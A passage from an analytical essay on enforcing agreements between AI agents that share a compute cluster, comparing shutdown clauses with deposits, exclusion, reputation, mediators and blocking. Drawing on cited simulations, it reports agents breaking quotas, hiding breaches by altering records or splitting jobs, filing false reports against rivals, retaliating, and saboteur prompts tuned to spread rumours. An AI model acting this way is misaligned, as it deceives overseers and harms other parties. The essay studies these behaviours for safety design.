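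Two further test conditions would separate the effect of the threat from the effect of removing offenders. In one, the agents read the clause but the host never enforces it. In the other, the host shuts down offenders without having told the agents that it would. If breaches fall before the first shutdown only when the agents have read the clause, the threat is probably working. If breaches fall only after shutdowns, the host is just removing the agents that commit them. Runs with the unenforced clause should be short, because they require the testers to deceive the agents and the clause works only until the agents notice that it isn't enforced.

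The number of runs matters more than the number of agents, because agents in the same run influence one another. Testers would need about 80 runs of each clause to reliably distinguish one that is breached in 20 percent of runs from one that is breached in 40 percent. Five runs, as in the town studies, would be far too few. Anthropic's 120 episodes per model would be enough for that comparison, but not to establish that breaches are very rare, because even if none of the 120 contained a breach, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5 percent.

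The testers should measure four things:

- **Violations:** They should count breaches from the simulator's own record, per run and per hour that an agent is active. Otherwise, shutting agents down would reduce the count automatically. The last hours need a separate count, since the customers in the contract study often waited until the end to cheat.
- **Concealment:** A clause may reduce the breaches that the host sees by encouraging agents to hide them. The testers should therefore record how many breaches the log misses, and whether agents alter records, split up jobs to stay below the trigger or move their overuse to a resource that has no meter.
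- **False reports:** Some runs should include a faulty meter or a slow machine that delays B's jobs through nobody's fault. Anthropic's agents took conflicting orders for sabotage, so B's agent may well blame A's. The testers should distinguish such mistakes from reports that an agent knew to be false.
- **Retaliation:** The testers should compare how often an offender harms an agent that has reported it with how often it harms agents that haven't. A count of attacks on reporters alone can't separate revenge from general aggression.

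If ordinary agents break the quota too rarely to show how well the host detects a breach, the testers could add an agent scripted to break it. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, put one uncooperative agent into groups of four that shared a resource, such as a stock of fish, for up to twelve rounds. Groups of GPT-4.1-mini agents always lasted all twelve rounds when everyone cooperated, but never did with one defector, when the resource ran out after 5.2 rounds on average.

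A test of the clause could borrow several of their types of defector. One takes too much while sounding polite, another makes promises that it plans to break, a third uses threats, and a fourth overuses the resource because it fears that others will do so first. The framework also favours plans that are hard to detect, which makes it a demanding test of the host's p. A test with scripted agents can measure how quickly the host stops a breach and whether honest agents start breaking the quota themselves while they wait, but it can't measure whether the clause deters breaches, because scripted agents follow their plans regardless of the penalty.

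The tests should include pairs of agents that run on different models, since copies of one model may find it unusually easy to reach a truce or to defect together. They should also use the operators' real prompts, including prompts to maximize profit. The host could then run the clause on the real cluster for a month, recording its verdicts without shutting down any agents. People could check those verdicts by hand to estimate q for real jobs, but the trial wouldn't measure deterrence, because no agent would risk being shut down.

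## Choosing between shutdown and other ways to enforce an agreement

Even if A and B test a self-termination clause and find that it deters breaches, another way of enforcing their agreement might work better. A company that breaks the agreement could forfeit a deposit or pay a fine to the other company. The host could raise the penalty with each breach, exclude an offender from the cluster, or publish the offender's record so that others avoid it. The host could also prevent breaches by scheduling jobs for both companies or refusing any job that would exceed a quota.

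| Device | Can the parties set its size? | What a wrong verdict destroys | Can the host undo it? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Hardly, since the loss depends on the agent's work | Unfinished work, and any memory the host deletes | Only if it kept a copy | An agent that is costly to replace |
| Deposit or fine paid to the victim | Yes, up to what the operator can pay | Nothing jointly, since the money changes hands | Yes, by returning the money | Assets and someone to hold them |
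| Graded penalties | Yes, step by step | Little at the first step | Usually, at the early steps | A lasting identity and a record of breaches |
| Exclusion | Partly, through its length | Joint gains while it lasts | It can readmit the agent but not return the time | A lasting identity |
| Reputation | Hardly, since others decide how to react | Future business | Slowly, if others notice the correction | A lasting identity and partners who read the record |
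| Mediator | There is no penalty | There is no verdict, but a bad mediator harms both sides | Only for later decisions | A party both sides trust |
| Blocking | There is no penalty | One refused job | Yes, by accepting the job later | Control over the act and a rule a program can check |

### A payment instead of a shutdown

A shutdown and a payment can deter equally well, but the shutdown can cost honest companies much more. If the false-trigger rate q is 0.05 and the shutdown loss V is 10, two honest agents earn 4 a round between them, but wrongful shutdowns cost them an average of 2 × 0.05 × 10 = 1. If each company instead leaves a deposit of 10, which the host pays to the other company after a conviction, company A loses an average of 0.5 a round through wrongful convictions of its own agent and gains 0.5 through those of company B's agent, so the two companies together keep all 4.

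The deposit deters if it is at least 1/(p − q), the same lower limit as for V. Unlike V, it has no upper limit, because the wrongful payments cancel out on average. Even the inaccurate host, with p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, could enforce the quota with a deposit slightly above 10, although no self-termination clause worked with that host. Each honest company would wrongly lose its deposit in one round out of five and receive the other's equally often, so both would need enough money to cover a run of wrongful losses.

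A payment also removes the temptation to waive the penalty after a breach. Two companies may both gain by cancelling a shutdown, but cancelling a payment helps the company that owes it only by taking the same amount from the other.

The drawback is that B now earns 10 whenever the host convicts A's agent, which gives B a reason to file false reports. As before, a charge for failed reports would remove the profit, but it would have to be large if B can forge evidence. A shutdown doesn't have this problem as long as B gets nothing from it. A deposit would also avoid the problem if the forfeited money went to a charity. The companies would then lose that money jointly, but they could limit the loss by choosing a smaller deposit. With the accurate host (p = 0.8, q = 0.05), a deposit of 1.33 is enough to deter violations, and donating forfeited deposits would cost two honest companies a combined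 average of only 0.13 a round.

Someone has to own the deposit. AI agents are not legal entities, as Chan and colleagues point out, so the operator will normally provide it. The deposit need not be cash. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests bonds of computing time that an agent forfeits if it violates a contract. It also suggests withholding an agent's pay until someone has checked the work, in which case a violator loses the pay plus a penalty proportional to the violation. B may want to know in advance that A can pay, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes cryptographic certificates that confirm "sufficient funds" without revealing a company's balance.

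A financial penalty can be as automatic as a shutdown. In *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026), a smart contract cuts a service provider's deposit after a failure and bars the provider until it tops the deposit back up. Like an automatic shutdown, this penalty is credible because it doesn't depend on anyone being willing to carry it out, but it allows the provider to return.

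### Four devices on the same games

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supporting cooperation among language models. Six models, all from 2024 or 2025, played in every combination, with instructions to maximise their own points. They played four games: a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the quota example, a trust game, a three-player game about contributing to a common pot, and a "traveler's dilemma" in which two sellers keep undercutting each other.

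With repetition, the same players met repeatedly. With reputation, players changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent record. In one version, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners. With mediation, the models proposed and voted on designs for a mediator, then decided whether to let the winning mediator move for them. With contracts, they proposed and voted on payments to one another that depended on their moves. The contract took effect only if every player accepted it.

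| Device | Score over four games (0 = all defect, 1 = all cooperate) | Payoff per player in the prisoner's dilemma | Score over four games after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 1.10 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 0.23 | 1.36 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | 1.41 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 1.77 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.83 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.84 | 1.00 |

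The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that earned more became more common. Selection removed the few cooperators when there was no device, but it removed the models that kept defecting when there was repetition, mediation or contracts.

In theory all four devices can support full cooperation, so the gaps must come from how the models used them. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts and mediation are easier to understand. A contract states how the payoffs change, and with a mediator the model only has to decide whether to delegate. With reputation, the model has to work out what a partner's history means, and showing more history made the scores worse. In 58 percent of their reasoning under reputation, the models mentioned uncertainty about what the others intended, which fits this explanation.

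Voting probably helped too, because the whole group needed only one good proposal. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 percent of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did. Mediation did worse than contracts mainly because two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate. Tewolde cautions that the comparison covers particular versions of each device, and that a reputation system with an agreed standard of good conduct might do better.

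The result for contracts in *CoopEval* doesn't directly support self-termination clauses. Both attach a stated consequence to a breach, but the contracts only move points between players, while a shutdown destroys points. The quota example shows the difference when detection is certain and the penalty is 2.

| Payoffs (A, B) | Fine of 2 paid to the other company | Shutdown with a loss of 2 |
|---|---|---|
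| Both keep the quota | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only A breaks it | 1, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Both break it | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

In both columns, each agent does better by keeping the quota, so two agents that never make mistakes would earn the same with either device. But the fine fully compensates B for a breach, while the shutdown leaves it with nothing. If each agent broke the quota by mistake in one round out of ten, the two companies would earn a combined 3.8 a round with the fine and 3.4 with the shutdown. The models in *CoopEval* made mistakes, so a version with shutdown would probably have scored lower than the contracts did. The payments also depended on the players' actual moves, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a faulty meter. The lesson that carries over is that a consequence works better if the agents can easily see how it changes their payoffs.

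### A marketplace with eighteen agents

Contracts did much worse in a more complicated setting. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulated a market of 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-V3 and told to care only about their own gains. Each agent could produce one of three goods. It lost 1 for each unit it produced and gained 3 for each unit of the other two goods it consumed. So it had to barter, and in any trade it could take its partner's goods without delivering its own.

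The market ran for 200 rounds under each of eight sets of rules. Ng and Shen added scripted agents that always cheated: four after round 50, four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150, which brought the cheaters to almost half the market. The table gives the average honest agent's total gains.

| Rules | Rounds 1–50, before the cheats arrived | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out trades | 359 | 1,556 |
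| Agents can cut links with cheats | 339 | 1,352 |
| Graded fines and suspension | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty paid to the victim | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation score | 283 | 1,105 |
| Court | 206 | 852 |
| Sanctions that agents pay to impose | 189 | 685 |

If both partners handed a trade to the mediator, it delivered both sides' goods, so neither could cheat. It charged nothing, and agents used it for 58 percent of trades. The court charged 1 to hear a complaint. A guilty agent paid 5, of which the victim received 3, and a false complaint cost the accuser another 2. Ng and Shen explain that these charges discouraged agents from using the court, so it rarely convicted anyone. Under the sanctions, an agent could spend 1 to take 3 from another, but each preferred to leave the expense to others.

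That explains why the court and the sanctions did little good, but not why honest agents earned so much less under them than with messages alone, even before the first cheat arrived. The extra options may have distracted them, or the differences may partly be chance, because Ng and Shen ran each set of rules only once. In a later test, they replaced the scripted cheats with agents given a simple prompt to do damage. Honest agents' gains under mediation rose by 14 percent, apparently because the saboteurs provided extra trading partners, which suggests how large chance effects or side effects could be. The mediator's 29 percent lead over messages alone is large enough to take seriously, but the order in the middle of the table could change if the experiment were repeated.

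Ng and Shen then rewrote the saboteurs' prompt several times to find a stronger attack. In the most effective version, the saboteurs spread rumours about honest agents' motives, tied each rumour to a real trade, and flooded the market with bait offers. This cut honest agents' gains by 13 percent, but they still gained much more than they did under the court.

Contracts did poorly in the marketplace but well in *CoopEval*, where they worked differently. In *CoopEval*, the players voted on one contract that covered the whole game. In the marketplace, agents had to propose, review and sign a new contract for each trade, and they completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only send messages. One side breached 21 percent of the 3,330 contracts that fell due, despite a penalty of 6, though the scripted cheats may account for many of these breaches. A and B would sign once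 for the whole life of their quota agreement, which is closer to *CoopEval*.

A mediator for the cluster would be a scheduler run by the host. If both companies hand over their jobs, the scheduler keeps both within their quotas. If only A does, the scheduler exceeds A's quota, so B gains nothing by staying out. Nobody has to detect a breach or lose anything, but the companies must trust the host and let it see their jobs. A mediator also can't guarantee something it doesn't control, such as whether a company keeps a trade secret.

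### Exclusion and reputation

Cutting links, which came second in the marketplace, is a mild form of exclusion. It is less risky than exclusion by a central rule because each agent decides for itself whom to avoid. If one agent wrongly avoids another, the other stays in the market and the two can reconnect later.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* tested such rules in simulations of social media marketing, competing chatbots and a shared fishery. Half the agents tended to break the rules, some because of their prompts and others because of earlier training on unrelated bad advice and insecure code. When any report was enough to permanently remove the accused agent, the badly trained agents filed false reports against competitors, although nobody had taught them to. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. The fishery went better because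 the badly trained agents there gained most by reporting agents that were overfishing.

Having a small model check each report helped in almost every setting. Removing any agent that filed a false report worked very well against agents explicitly told to abuse the system, but it also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake. In one setting, it did worse than removing agents at random.

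The most reliable rule instead gave an accuser less influence after each false report. Every agent started with a reliability of 0.67, enough for one report to trigger a check. If the first false report counts three times as much as a true one, reliability falls to 0.33 after one false report, and it then takes two reports to trigger a check. After two false reports, reliability falls to 0.17 and it takes four. This rule came first or second in 11 of 12 settings. The host could use it for complaints about the quota, whatever the penalty is.

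If A's agent can work on another cluster, it loses less from exclusion than from a shutdown that also deletes its memory. Exclusion therefore deters less, but it also does less harm if the verdict is wrong. Damage to the agent's reputation extends the loss to other clusters. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models an agent whose business depends on its record, and finds that this can keep the agent honest without legal enforcement if a new identity is expensive and a good record takes a long time to rebuild. Suppose a good record is worth 0.5 a day to A. If rebuilding it takes ten days, A loses up to 5, which is more than the 1.33 needed with the accurate host. If rebuilding it takes one day, A loses at most 0.5. The model therefore adds deposits as a second safeguard.

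Since operators can replace agents with copies, it makes sense to attach the record to the operator. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* goes further, proposing that an owner could permanently lose the right to deploy new agents. The owner would lose much more than if one agent were shut down, so a wrong verdict would be a much worse mistake.

### Do graded penalties suit agents?

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared resources such as pastures and irrigation water. One feature she identified as important for lasting cooperation was graduated sanctions, which start small and grow if the offender persists or the offence is serious. A shared cluster is a similar resource, so her finding is relevant, but some of the reasons it holds for people may not apply to agents.

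Protection against mistakes does carry over. With q = 0.05, an honest agent has a 40 percent chance of at least one wrongful conviction in ten rounds, but only a 9 percent chance of two or more. If the host shuts an agent down only after a second conviction, far fewer honest agents lose their work. An agent that breaks the quota every round still reaches its second conviction after 2.5 rounds on average when p is 0.8. The first conviction must also carry a penalty, or every agent could break the quota until the host caught it once. That penalty should be at least 1.33, and the host can impose it through a short pause or by taking part of a deposit.

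The effect on the offender is more doubtful. A small fine reminds a villager of the rule, and the villager will remember the fine and have to face the neighbours. An agent, however, may start its next run with no memory of being fined. *Deliberative Curation* therefore treats penalties for such agents as containment. The system limits what an offender can do, publishes the offender's status so that the agent and its operator can look it up, and notifies the operator when the penalties become serious. The operator, rather than the agent, then learns from the warning and can repair the agent before anyone shuts it down.

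There is little evidence that graded penalties work. The simulation in *Deliberative Curation* never used its graded penalties. In Ng and Shen's marketplace, a program gave persistent cheats a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6, and finally a three-round suspension, and it relaxed the penalty after two clean rounds. Honest agents earned 7 percent more than with messages alone and shared the gains more equally than under any other rules, but these results come from a single run. In the simulated town, however, the main offender usually offended again on the turn after a sanction.

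### The strongest case for shutdown

Shutdown is most useful when the operator has few assets, the violation could do more harm than any fine would cover, and the proof is clear.

Suppose a small company has 5 in the bank, but its agent is doing work worth 70 to it that no copy could resume. The agent could gain 50 by selling a partner's data. With p = 0.8, a deposit would have to be at least 62.5 to deter the sale, which the company can't pay. A shutdown would deter it, because the expected loss is 56, more than the 50 gained. But neither would deter a company that has no money and can restart its agent in a minute.

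Serious harm is a reason for shutdown even if the threat deters nobody, because stopping the agent prevents the next violation. The host still has to consider how often it convicts innocent agents. In the earlier example, where 5 of 100 agents broke the rule, only 46 percent of the convicted agents were guilty. If each shutdown causes a loss of 10, prevention alone justifies it only if a guilty agent would otherwise do more than about 22 of further harm. A quota breach causes B a loss of 2, so the agent would have to repeat it more than ten times. One leak of customer records could easily do more harm than that. But a pause would stop the leak just as well while someone investigates, so there is no case for permanent shutdown until the review is finished.

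Requiring clear proof removes most of the remaining objection. If the only admissible evidence is a pair of contradictory signed messages, as with Ethereum's validators, q might be 0.0001. With a loss of 10 per wrongful shutdown, two honest companies would then lose an average of 0.002 a round between them, instead of 1.

Violations that are this harmful and this easy to prove are often also easy to block, because a rule that can detect a forbidden act in a signed record can usually block it beforehand. Hyland-Wood and colleagues recommend blocking for acts that must never happen and penalties for acts that nobody can block in advance. Blocking can also hinder honest agents. They cite a system that solved 77 percent of a set of tasks with its security protection and 84 percent without it, but they did not measure this effect in their own town. Shutdown is therefore most useful for acts that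 happen outside the host's control but leave proof, such as an agent publishing a signed document that it had promised to keep secret.

### A decision procedure

The parties can work through these steps in order and stop at the first device that is sufficient.

1. If the host can block the breach, or act for both sides, without stopping much honest work, it should do that. In the cluster, it can refuse to run jobs above the quota, and A and B need no penalty for exceeding it.
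2. If the act can't be blocked but the operators have assets, each should leave a deposit of at least g/(p − q), where g is the gain from a breach. The agreement should pay it to the victim only if false reports are costly or hard to make.
3. If the operators can't afford the deposit but expect to deal with each other for a long time, under names that are expensive to replace, they can rely on temporary exclusion and a shared record of breaches.
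4. If none of these is enough, the parties should check whether shutdown would work. For each of them, V has to lie between g/(p − q) and b/q, where b is the benefit of the agreement, and the loss has to fall on whoever decides whether to keep the promise. If V is too small or q is too high, they should not sign.
5. If they do choose shutdown, it should come after the pause and review described earlier, and the host should make it permanent only for violations that are both serious and proven.
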